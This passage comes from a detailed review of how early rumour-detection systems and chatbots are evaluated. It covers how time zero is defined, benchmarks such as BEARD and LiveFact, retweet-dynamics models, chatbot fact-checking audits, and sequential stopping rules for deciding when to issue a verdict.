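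RE19 behaves differently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that data from more than one platform require more comments, but the evidence for this is thin. With 81 test posts and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, while accuracy rose by only 9 points between using the post alone and using all comments. Also, 49% of the test posts are false, against 24% of the training posts, and this difference could be lowering accuracy at every checkpoint.

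### Where to put time zero

Most tests use the definition in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025), which sets time zero at the timestamp of the first post in an item and dates every later post relative to it. The definition of an item therefore affects what these tests measure.

In Liu and colleagues' data, an item is one post with its comments, and the clock starts when the post appears. A platform could time detection the same way on live posts. However, the post may repeat a claim that people have shared for years, and some of its first comments may link to an existing fact-check. A high score after one hour would then show only that the detector can recognise an old rumour quickly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when the rumours in their data were debunked.

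In other archives, an item is a claim together with all the posts that the builders found about it. Time zero should then be the start of the rumour, which can be very hard to locate. Nguyen (2017), in *A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection*, gives the example of tweets about Robert Byrd, a US senator, having been a member of the Ku Klux Klan. Several such tweets appeared almost every day for a long time. In 2016 a picture of Byrd kissing Hillary Clinton set off a sudden burst of them. (Byrd had in fact belonged to the Klan as a young man. The Snopes pages that Nguyen cites are about photographs, so even the claim whose start one is looking for is open to argument.)

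To compare definitions, suppose the background rate is about one tweet every six hours. Suppose also that the picture appears at 09:00 on a Wednesday, someone first questions it at 10:30, a detector raises an alert at noon, and tweeting peaks between 20:00 and 21:00.

| Definition of time zero | Time zero in the example | Delay of the noon alert | When anyone could know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post ever about the claim | Years earlier | Years | Never for certain, since users delete posts |
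| First post in the archive | 30 days earlier, if the builders searched back that far | 30 days | Once the archive is complete |
| First tweet in the 48 hours before the peak hour | Monday, 23:00 | 37 hours | After the peak |
| Start of the burst | Wednesday, 09:00 | 3 hours | Soon afterwards, once the posting rate has clearly risen |
| First doubt | Wednesday, 10:30 | 1.5 hours | At once, if the system recognises the doubt |

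The same alert can be years late or 90 minutes late, depending on when the clock starts. Starting it at the first doubt gives the shortest delay, partly because this leaves out the time when people shared the picture without questioning it. This definition also fails for rumours that nobody questions, and doubt tends to build up slowly. A classifier using only one of Nguyen's features, the share of tweets with words such as "hoax" or "not true", stayed below 70% accuracy for the first 32 hours.

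Nguyen used the third definition in the table, which sets time zero at the first tweet in the 48 hours before the hour with the most tweets. Observation ends 48 hours after time zero. This focuses the test on the period platforms care about, when the rumour is spreading, and avoids counting years of background chatter as delay. But no live system can apply the rule, because nobody knows that an hour was the peak until posting has declined, and even then a higher peak may follow. A rumour that the rapper Tupac Shakur was still alive surged in 2012, 2015 and 2016. The 2012 peak was the highest, but if 2016 had been higher, time zero would have moved by four years.

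The rule also starts the clock at different points for old rumours and sudden news. When a rumour has a steady background of tweets, the first tweet in the window usually falls almost 48 hours before the peak. In the Byrd example, a detector at the one-hour checkpoint would have a single background tweet from Monday night and nothing about the picture. For a sudden event, time zero is one of the first reports. *On Early-stage Debunking Rumors on Twitter* (Nguyen, Li and Niederée, 2017), a companion study with the same rule, traces the 2016 Munich shooting. The gunman opened fire at 17:52, and the first tweet in the data is from 18:22, probably because the study collected only English tweets. The one-hour checkpoint therefore falls 90 minutes after the shooting began.

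In Nguyen's data, rumours span 1,679.6 days on average and news events 4.5 days. The first hour therefore often contains background chatter for a rumour but breaking coverage for a news event. This difference may help a classifier separate the two classes, and might partly explain why the companion study reports over 80% accuracy in the first hour.

### The comparison with Snopes

Nguyen also compared the detector with human fact-checkers. The detector combined a neural network that rated single tweets with about 50 other features, and it had to separate 180 rumours from 180 news events. It was 82% accurate after one hour, 84% after six, 87% after 24 and 91% after 48. Editors at the fact-checking site Snopes needed 25.49 hours on average, and Nguyen concludes that the detector reached 87% accuracy in that time.

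Nguyen estimated the human figure from tweets, taking the first tweet about each rumour that mentioned "@snopes" or contained "urbanlegend" as the moment of debunking. Such a tweet could come from a reader asking Snopes to look into the story before any verdict existed, or from a reader who found the article days after publication. To avoid matching a verdict to the wrong surge of an old rumour, as with Tupac, Nguyen counted only tweets within 72 hours before or after time zero.

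This cut-off removes every slower verdict, so it probably makes the fact-checkers look faster than they were. *Call Attention to Rumors* (2017) cites average reporting times of 54 hours for Snopes and 72 hours for the Weibo platform's own debunking service. The cut-off also allows verdicts from before the clock started. Snopes's debunking of a rumour that okra cures diabetes came 55 hours before Nguyen's time zero, and the slowest verdict came 71 hours after it. An average over such a range can be misleading. Three rumours with delays of −55, 60 and 71 hours would average about 25 hours, although no verdict came near that time.

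The machine had several advantages that the average does not show. Nguyen wrote the search queries for tweets by hand, using descriptions of rumours on Snopes and a similar site. Somebody had therefore already noticed each rumour and worked out what it claimed, whereas the human delay includes the time editors took to notice it. The machine's task was also easier, because it only had to tell rumours from large news events, while Snopes had to establish whether a story was true and explain why. At 87% accuracy, the machine would misclassify about 47 of the 360 events. The fact-checkers could hardly be wrong in this test, because their verdicts decided which items counted as rumours.

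The news events and rumours also came from different sources. Of the 270 news events Nguyen originally collected, 230 came from a corpus of tweets from October and November 2012, while the rumours date from 2009 to 2016. As with Twitter 16, a detector can exploit this difference. One feature, the average time since a tweet's author had joined Twitter, tends to be higher in later years, and it ranked among the ten most important in the first 18 hours. Nguyen shuffled the events before dividing them into training and test sets, so clues of this kind would have worked in the test.

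A fairer comparison would start both clocks when a rumour first reached a system or an editor, use the articles' publication times, and include slow verdicts. It would also count the detector's false alarms, which a newsroom would have to check. The detector could still be faster, since it can give some answer within an hour and a fact-checker often can't. The published comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the detector would lose.

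*Call Attention to Rumors* similarly compares its detector's average lag of 20.47 hours with the 54 and 72 hours. At that point, precision was 74% on Twitter and 72% on Weibo, and recall was 69% and 70%. But in this test, the detectors could train on the same rumours they were evaluated on, with training data added in chronological order. A detector would have no labelled posts about a new rumour, so 20 hours is not an estimate of how long it would need to detect one.

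### Missing early posts and the BEARD dataset

When the clock starts at the first post in an archive, its accuracy depends on whether the archive includes the earliest posts. Zeng and Gao (2022), in *Early Rumor Detection Using Neural Hawkes Process with a New Benchmark Dataset*, argue that the standard datasets lack these posts. The datasets' builders set fixed time limits on searches or began collecting tweets only after a story had broken, and their process did not require them to look for earlier posts.

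Zeng and Gao searched again for posts about two rumours, one of which concerns a picture of a butterfly with translucent wings. In an older Twitter dataset, where each item is a whole claim, the earliest post about the picture dates from 7 July 2015. The new search found a post from 8 February 2013, a reply from June 2013 calling the picture fake, and a reply from September 2014 tracing it to a Photoshop contest. A detector that flagged the rumour on 8 July 2015 would be one day late measured from the dataset's earliest post, but 880 days late measured from the earliest post in the new search.

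The other rumour was that the street artist Banksy had made a drawing in tribute to the victims of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. In PHEME the conversation starts at midnight on 8 January, and the first denial comes at 14:39. Zeng and Gao found a post from 20:09 the evening before and a denial from 23:48. Their findings move the start back by less than four hours, but the first denial by almost 15. In PHEME a detector that relies on denials seems to have nothing to work with for more than half a day, but it would have had a denial 3 hours and 39 minutes after the earlier post. Missing posts can therefore make a detector look slower than it would have been, as well as faster. These individual examples do not establish how large the gap typically is.

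Zeng and Gao built BEARD, a benchmark for early detection. They started from claims on Snopes and searched several fact-checking sites for the earliest debunking of each one. For each claim, they made many search queries from the title and text by replacing words with synonyms and dropping words one at a time while keeping names. They then searched Twitter backwards from the debunking, a fixed number of days at a time, and stopped when a step found less than 1% as many new posts as the step before. They kept the conversations whose opening post closely resembled the claim, and removed all posts from after the debunking so that no post could reveal the answer by linking to the verdict.

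BEARD contains 531 rumours and 667 non-rumours, reported between March 2015 and January 2021, with about 3.3 million posts. Its conversations last about 1,400 to 1,700 hours on average, compared with 10 to 19 hours in PHEME.

The backward search finds earlier posts, but it does not establish where a rumour begins. With a steady background of posts, as in the Byrd example, every step would find about as many posts as the last, and the search would continue back through years of chatter. If a rumour went quiet between surges, the search could stop at the gap and miss the earlier surge. Zeng and Gao adjusted the step lengths by hand to reduce this risk. Their 1% threshold was a compromise, since a lower one brought in more irrelevant posts. The search also misses posts that users had deleted, which is one reason they used only claims from the last six years.

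BEARD has other limits as a test. Its rumours average almost 5,000 posts each and its non-rumours fewer than 1,000, so the number of posts may help a detector predict the label. BEARD also uses a random split, so it has the same problems as other random splits.

Even so, detector rankings depend on the dataset. A BERT model that read only the first post was 83.9% accurate on PHEME, beating every system in the comparison that read more. On BEARD it was 56.5% accurate and came last. Zeng and Gao traced its success on PHEME to words such as "breaking", "hostages" and "shot", which are strongly associated with the labels there, perhaps because journalists picked the source tweets from timelines of breaking news. Their own detector, HEARD, which determines when to make its prediction, took just under six hours on average to do so on PHEME when given up to 48 hours. They warn that such speed "could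 be an illusion", because the posts treated as early may come from the middle of the rumour's spread.

### What "within N hours" can mean

A result such as 87% at 24 hours means that a classifier reached 87% accuracy using posts dated up to 24 hours after a starting point, or time zero, that the researchers chose. Such results are most useful for comparing detectors on the same archive with the same time zero. In Nguyen's test, the full system scored 82% after one hour and an older method scored 69%. Both used the same time zero, so a misplaced one is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

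A score of 87% at 24 hours does not mean that the detector found 87% of rumours within a day, which would be its recall. A checkpoint test also requires an answer for every item at every checkpoint. A detector could correctly call a post a rumour after one hour, change its answer after six and change it back after 24. The test would count it right at two of the three checkpoints but would not show when a platform should have acted.

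Hours are most meaningful when the item is a single post and the clock starts at posting. The median tweet takes about 80 minutes to collect half of its impressions, so a typical tweet has not quite half by the one-hour checkpoint. For a claim that has circulated for years, the time since the first post is much less informative than how many people have yet to see it. Researchers can measure that remaining audience in an archive, where the peak is known, provided they use it only to score the detector and not as input to it. In the invented Byrd example, the noon alert came years after the first tweet and eight hours before the peak.

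## What can be known in the first hours

A checkpoint test scores the answer a detector gives after one hour against a verdict that may have taken days to reach. A lucky guess then counts as correct, and "nobody knows yet" counts as a mistake even when it was the only reasonable answer. Archives tend to merge three descriptions of a claim that a test has to keep separate to score early answers fairly.

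A claim is unverified until someone establishes whether it is true. It is implausible if it conflicts with what an informed person would expect, and false if it conflicts with the facts. The Austin bus tweet was plausible, unverified for some time, and false from the start. The claim that Robert Byrd once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan is true, though it strikes many people as implausible. New evidence can settle whether a claim is true, and a better-informed reader may find it more or less plausible, but neither changes whether it is true.

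A single post can mix these. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes a post about John F. Kennedy's back brace. The picture of Kennedy having the brace fastened contained an invisible watermark from an AI image tool, so AI had made or edited it. Kennedy did wear a brace. The post also blamed the brace for his death, but a published review of his medical records calls the brace's role in his death disputed. One label for the whole post would be wrong about at least one of the picture, the claim that he wore a brace, and the claim about his death.

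### The argument that early detection is impossible

There is a simple argument that no system can detect falsehood early. A verdict needs evidence, which is missing in the first hours, so an early verdict must rest on features that merely tend to accompany falsehood, such as style, the reputation of the account or the speed of reposting. A detector that relies on these features will fail whenever a true story shares them.

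The starting point holds for verdicts, but platforms also make decisions that don't require one, and traits that correlate with falsehood can justify some of these. Suppose that 2% of all posts are false, but 30% of posts with a certain combination of traits are. Labelling every post with those traits as false would be wrong 70% of the time, but checking them before other posts would be a sensible use of a fact-checker's time.

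Evidence is not always missing in the first hours. It may exist offline, as when Tableau knew from the first minute that it had hired the Austin buses. It may also be online already, because a new post can repeat an old falsehood or contradict a fact recorded years ago.

### Old evidence against new posts

Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, tuned an AI agent on about 200 examples and then ran it overnight on 82 photographs newly collected from X. Many of the checks led back to older fact-checking work, and some of the photographs had been debunked ten years earlier.

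Other pictures were new, and the agent refuted them with older evidence. One appeared to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shop's shelves and found the publisher's announcement of a June 2005 release for that edition. All of this evidence was at least 15 years older than the post. Another picture showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a February 2023 photograph from a film set, in which he wears different clothes but holds the same paper in front of the same truck and white car.

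Caulfield calls the checks brilliant but says they still need human validation. The run is good evidence that old facts can show whether many new posts are true. He gives no count of errors, though, so it is weak evidence of how reliably an agent uses those facts.

Developers have also automated the search for earlier verdicts. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with a text embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. This model finds the earlier fact-checks that most resemble a post. A language model then discards the irrelevant ones, summarises the rest, and uses them with their ratings to predict whether the post is true. The pipeline can run as soon as a post appears. Its typical mistake is to match a new event with an old hoax. If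 fact-checkers debunked a picture of a flooded airport in 2017 and the airport really floods in 2026, the closest match will wrongly indicate that the new flood is a hoax.

A model may fail to reproduce a verdict even when it is already online. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. The models performed poorly even with web search. They had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is much harder than separating true from false, so the result probably understates how often they would recognise a plain hoax.

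Some falsehoods, such as the rumour about vaccines and sharks, have no earlier evidence to contradict them, and neither do fresh reports from a breaking event. Fabricators can also choose claims that the available evidence cannot settle. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models produce 5,880 misleading articles and used an AI agent with web search to check them. Some articles cited real institutions and government agencies, and the agent could not settle their claims without an expert or non-public data. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing them. Waiting a day or a week may not improve the evidence on claims like these.

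### What the first retweets reveal

When no evidence is available, a detector has to rely on features that correlate with falsehood. How a post spreads is an attractive one because it doesn't depend on the topic. Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media*, tested it on 13,650 retweet cascades of true and false rumours.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a description of events in which each event makes further ones more likely for a while. The expected rate of new retweets at time t is

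λ(t) = Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over all tweets i posted before t,

where the function φ gives the influence of each earlier tweet, which depends on how long ago it appeared and on a "mark" for its strength. The mark reflects, for example, how many followers the user has. Suppose the original tweet starts by attracting six retweets an hour and its influence halves every 30 minutes. One retweet arrives after 20 minutes, with a starting influence of two an hour that fades equally fast. Half an hour after the original, the expected rate is 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.79, or about 4.6 retweets an hour.

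Naumzik and Feuerriegel fitted one such process to false rumours and another to true ones, then labelled each new cascade according to the process that described it better. The model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its recall on false rumours and its recall on true ones, was 65%. Its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false rumour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, was 69%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures. The AUC was about 70% whether the model made its prediction 30 minutes or 24 hours after the first tweet.

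That stability is encouraging for early warning but hard to interpret. If the accuracy came from the shape of the cascade, a full day of retweets would probably help more than half an hour of them. The model also uses the topic of the original tweet and characteristics of the user who posted it, which are available in the first minute. These may account for much of the accuracy, in which case the result is weaker evidence about spread than the paper's title suggests.

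The findings that made spread look promising, such as the greater depth of false cascades in Vosoughi and colleagues' Twitter data, also compare cascades of very different sizes. A cascade with 10,000 retweets has far more chances to grow a long chain than one with 100, so false cascades could be deeper simply because more people shared them. Testing whether false cascades have a distinctive shape would require pairing each one with a true cascade of the same size. Nearly all cascades are small in the first half hour, so a detector that has in fact learned to recognise large cascades rather than false ones has little information to use.

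An accuracy of 65% is too low to justify a warning label on a post. Naumzik and Feuerriegel propose using classifiers to choose which tweets go to human fact-checkers, and for that purpose even a modest improvement on chance can save time.

### Labels that change with the evidence

Time-dependent ground truth gives each claim one label for what eventually proved to be the case and a separate label for what the evidence supported at each moment. The bus tweet's eventual label is "false", but its label for the first hour would be "ambiguous". A test that uses the labels for each moment can reward a detector for reporting that the evidence is inconclusive.

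*LiveFact* is the most developed benchmark of this kind. Its team collected 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025 and gathered about 34 pieces of evidence for each. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims, split about evenly between real, fake and ambiguous, and the team reviewed every claim in at least three rounds. Reviewers then decided which label the evidence supported at each of the three cut-offs around the headline's date.

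| Evidence ends | Real | Fake | Ambiguous | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 | 84% |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 | 36% |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 | 34% |

The team scored each model against both sets of labels. Its "classification mode" uses the eventual verdict at every cut, and its "inference mode" uses the label that the evidence supported. The table below gives results for six of the 18 models in the main test, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two rows, calculated from the label counts, give the scores for a program that always answers "ambiguous" and for one that follows the evidence perfectly.

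| Model | Accuracy against eventual verdict, three days before | Accuracy against evidence, three days before | Macro-F1 against evidence, three days before | Accuracy against evidence, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 82.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 78.7 | 60.3 | 50.1 |
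| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 69.4 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 84.2 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| Perfect use of evidence | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over the team's 12 measures, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came first with 72.4, just ahead of gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The average does not show how differently the models behaved. Before the event, GPT-5.2 correctly withheld a verdict on most claims, while Llama 3.3 70B kept labelling claims real or fake and was right less than a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B looked cautious at the first cutoff, but it was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived.

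The perfect program scores only 49.3 against the eventual verdict, because at that point the evidence settles 694 claims and another 1,473 remain ambiguous for good. A program can score higher only by guessing correctly about claims that the evidence has not yet settled. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b both did, presumably by relying on how the claims sounded or on general knowledge, which are the kind of correlates that the impossibility argument describes. An ordinary archive test would count these guesses as skill.

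The team describes classification mode as forcing a model to choose between real and fake, but the published scores suggest that each model gave one set of answers, with "ambiguous" always allowed, and the team marked it twice. In a second edition, from December 2025, the two sets of labels have identical totals at the last cut, and all eight models tested have exactly the same scores in both modes there. The contrast between modes is still useful, but it compares two ways of marking and doesn't show how a model behaves when it has to choose.

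GPT-5.2 erred mostly by being too cautious. Of the 1,390 claims that the evidence showed to be fake on the day of the headline, it called 83% fake, 11% ambiguous and only three claims real. It returned no answer for the remaining 6%, which the team attributes to safety filters reacting to sensitive topics. A platform using it to catch false claims on the first day would miss about one in six.

### How far LiveFact resembles a breaking rumour

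Some of that caution may be correct, because the evidence in *LiveFact* consists only of headlines with their sources and publication times. The team kept no article text, for copyright reasons. One claim marked as fake was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" on the grounds that the coverage did not clearly confirm it. The team counts this as an error, citing contradictions in official minutes, but headlines alone would seldom rule out a private demand.

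The claims also differ from real rumours. The model that wrote them had the complete evidence, including reports from after the event, whereas people who start rumours don't know how the story will end. It was told to give ambiguous claims features such as a private motive stated as fact or a small unrecorded action. For an event involving astronauts stranded on China's space station, the ambiguous claim was that officials had delayed a docking to suit television bulletins. A detector could learn to answer "ambiguous" whenever a claim mentions a hidden motive, without reading any evidence. Real rumours are also more likely to be resolved than the benchmark's claims, a third of which are ambiguous and never resolved.

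The first evidence cutoff is three days before the headline, when most of the events had not yet happened. Unsurprisingly, the evidence leaves 84% of the claims open, and no detector on a platform would have to judge them that early. By the end of the headline's date, the evidence already settles 96% of the claims that it would ever settle. No cutoff falls within the hours when people are sharing a story and reporters are still checking it. The team considered finer intervals but found that many web pages give only the day of publication, and that relying on precise timestamps risked including later information.

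### What a model remembers

Replay can hide later posts and pages from a language model, but not what the model learned in training. A model trained on Snopes articles up to 2025 will have learned the verdicts on many rumours from 2016, even if the test shows it only the first tweet. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, therefore determines whether a test on old claims measures judgement or memory. GPT-5.2 has a cutoff of August 2025, so it could not have learned about the November events in training. This protection weakens with newer models, so the *LiveFact* team plans to release new events every month. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and the scores in the table describe an older generation of models.

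The team also built a test for memorisation by replacing the names in each claim, its background note and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta", and leaving the rest unchanged. A model that reasons from the evidence should give the same answers, while one that has memorised the benchmark should do worse.

To check that this works, the team deliberately leaked the benchmark to a copy of Qwen3-30B by training it on the benchmark's answers, mixed with general exercises. With evidence up to three days after the headline, changing the names lowered the original model's accuracy from 77.0% to 71.4% and the copy's from 99.9% to 84.8%.

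The SSA factor summarises the effect in one number: the fall in score times the share of answers that change, times 100. It is 0.08 for the untouched model and 5.18 for the copy. The 0.08 looks too low, because the team reports that only 1.5% of the untouched model's answers changed, yet its accuracy fell by 5.6 points at the last cut. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers that change. The accuracies still show a clear difference between the two models.

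The experiment used an extreme leak, in which the model had seen the exact questions and answers. A leak would be harder to detect in a model that had only read news coverage of the same events. Changing names also prevents a model from using legitimate knowledge, such as who holds an office, so the small fall for the untouched model does not mean that it benefited from a leak.

According to *LiveFact*, the AdvFake benchmark from *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2025) generates deceptive items in real time to stress-test models that retrieve evidence. AdvFake focuses on resistance to deception, while *LiveFact* focuses on recognising when evidence is insufficient.

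### Claims less than a day old

Testing on real claims as they appear also avoids both memorised answers and invented claims. For *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims published within the previous 24 hours. They then compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with those of their system, RealTiCheck, which searches the web and uses language models to decide whether the evidence supports a claim.

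The system calls a claim supported when the share of evidence supporting it reaches a threshold. If three of eight retrieved articles support a claim, it passes at a threshold of 25% and fails at 75%. The higher threshold gave a precision of 0.88 for supported claims, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of the claims the system passed. The lower threshold gave the better balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest a higher threshold for routine work and a lower one when missing a claim would have serious consequences.

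These scores are for claims that the evidence supports. A newsroom can use them to judge how far to trust the system when it labels a story as supported. A platform looking for falsehoods needs the scores for the "not supported" class, but that class includes both false claims and true ones that nobody has reported yet, and there may be many of the latter in the first 24 hours.

The fact-checkers judged each claim on the evidence available at the time, so the comparison is fair for early decisions. However, it measures the system against professional opinion rather than the eventual truth. If the system and the fact-checkers both accepted a report that was discredited two days later, the test would count the system's answer as correct. Checking the same 174 claims again after a month would show how often that happened and whether the system or the fact-checkers had been misled more often.

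The professionals did not always agree with one another either. On the claims where their verdicts were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 for supported claims was 0.87. Those claims were probably easier, so the score is best read as performance on clear cases. When qualified people reach different verdicts from the same evidence, no detector can agree with all of them.

RealTiCheck also reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmark datasets. Using only mainstream news as evidence improved the score by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. The mainstream filter may help less with new claims, because established outlets often take hours to report a story and the filter could leave the system without evidence until then.

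### Chatbots and breaking news

About one in ten Americans now uses AI chatbots for news at least sometimes, and a chatbot acts as a misinformation detector whenever someone asks it whether a story is true. Chatbots can search the web for evidence published after their knowledge cutoff, but searching also exposes them to whatever is online at the time.

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services, for a total of 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Accuracy averaged 79.3% on questions from the Hindi service and about 89 to 91% on the others. Over 70% of the wrong answers came from failing to find a suitable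 source or relying on one that gave different facts. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always read it correctly.

The BBC had already published the answer to every question, so the test measures how well a chatbot finds fresh reporting. It doesn't cover the period before reliable reporting exists. In a smaller trial with free-form answers, accuracy was 16 to 17% lower.

A further experiment was closer to asking about a rumour. Over four days, the researchers altered one detail in each question from the US and Canadian service, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the alterations but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% but often retrieved the correct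 facts anyway. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but users who ask about a rumour will still tend to phrase the question as if the rumour were true.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims currently in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The rate rose partly because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots avoided questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered every prompt in 2025. Detectors differ in a similar way, since some may answer "ambiguous" and others must choose true or false.

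The rate is an imperfect measure of what an ordinary reader would see. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the prompts imitate three kinds of user, including people who ask leading questions and people who want help producing propaganda. NewsGuard (2025) reported a 40% fail rate in an audit of June 2025, when false claims about breaking events often circulated before reliable reports. That rate counted refusals to answer as failures, along with repetitions of the claim, so a chatbot that correctly said it was too early to tell could have failed.

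More recent results are better, though not directly comparable. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That audit used ten claims, so one unusually convincing hoax could noticeably change the result. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test using 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

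Those narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the results came out at the end of August. Fact-checkers and journalists had had weeks or months to publish refutations of most of them, so the test measures how chatbots handle propaganda once evidence exists. Asking the same question before and after a fact-check appears would isolate the effect of that evidence. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims before and after writing about them. Models gave it misinformation at both stages, so publishing a fact-check did not reliably correct their answers.

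## Choosing when to decide

At any time after a post appears, a detector can give a verdict on the evidence so far or wait for more. Waiting usually makes the verdict more reliable, but people keep reading the post in the meantime. Checkpoint tests fix the decision times in advance, whereas a stopping rule determines after each new piece of evidence whether the detector gives a verdict or keeps waiting, so the decision time can vary between posts.

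### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the basic stopping rule during the Second World War. Suppose that a post is either false or true, and that replies arrive one at a time. For each reply x, the test compares how often such a reply appears under false posts with how often it appears under true ones, and multiplies the ratios:

L = [P(x₁ | false) / P(x₁ | true)] × … × [P(xₙ | false) / P(xₙ | true)]

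The test has an upper threshold A and a lower threshold B. It declares the post false once L reaches A, declares it true once L falls to B, and waits for another reply while L is in between.

The thresholds depend on the error rates the platform will accept. Let α be the share of true posts that the test wrongly declares false, and β the share of false posts that it wrongly declares true. The test declares a post false only after a run of replies that is at least A times as probable for a false post as for a true one. Summing over all such runs shows that the probability of declaring a false post false, 1 − β, is at least A times the probability of declaring a true post false, α. So A is at most (1 − β)/α. Wald's approximation sets A equal to this upper limit and, by the same argument, B to β/(1 − α).

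Suppose 30% of replies under false posts express doubt, compared with 10% under true posts. Each doubting reply then multiplies L by 3, and every other reply multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the platform accepts a 5% rate for each type of error, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If it accepts only 1%, A is 99.

Suppose the first eight replies are doubt, other, doubt, other, other, doubt, other, doubt. The values of L after each reply are 3, 2.3, 7, 5.4, 4.2, 12.7, 9.9 and 29.6, so the 5% test classifies the post as false at the eighth reply. The 1% test continues. If the next three replies are other, doubt, doubt, L reaches 207 and the 1% test stops at the eleventh reply.

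| Accepted rate of each error | Threshold A | Replies needed if all express doubt | Average replies needed, false post | Average replies needed, true post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3 | 17 | 23 |
| 1% | 99 | 5 | 29 | 39 |

The averages come from Wald's approximation and are a little too low, because L usually overshoots the threshold on the last reply. Cutting both error rates to a fifth takes about 70% more replies. A test that fixed the number of replies in advance would need about 40 for the 5% level. If the replies are independent and the rates of doubt stay constant, no test with the same error rates needs fewer replies on average than Wald's.

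L measures only the evidence from the replies, so the platform must combine it with the odds that the post was false before any replies came in. If 2% of posts are false, those odds are 1 to 49. An L of 19 raises them to 19 to 49, a 28% probability that the post is false. Being 95% sure would take an L of 931, which requires at least seven doubting replies in a row.

Real replies break both of the test's assumptions. People copy one another, so ten replies repeating the same denial are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The rates also change over time. *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022), a survey, reports that users tend to question a rumour early on and that denials increase later if it is false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) describes a study of nine breaking news events in which users tended to support unverified rumours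 at first and debunk the false ones only later. A test that used constant rates could therefore mistake early support for evidence of truth. Instead, researchers have mostly trained detectors to learn a stopping rule from past conversations.

### ERD: a reward for stopping

*Early Rumour Detection* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ERD, which links two neural networks. The first reads posts in small batches, updates a running summary of the conversation and estimates the probability that the conversation is about a rumour. The second uses the same summary to estimate the value of stopping and of continuing, and chooses the option with the higher value. When it stops, the first network's current prediction becomes final.

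The team trained the second network by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The network receives a reward of log M for stopping with a correct verdict, where M is the number of correct verdicts so far. It receives a large penalty P for stopping with a wrong verdict and a small penalty ε each time it continues. Suppose it gains 5 for a correct verdict, loses 10 for a wrong one and loses 0.01 for waiting. It should then wait for one more batch of posts if that raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 0.01/15, or about 0.07 percentage points. The balance between speed and accuracy therefore depends heavily on the penalties the designers choose.

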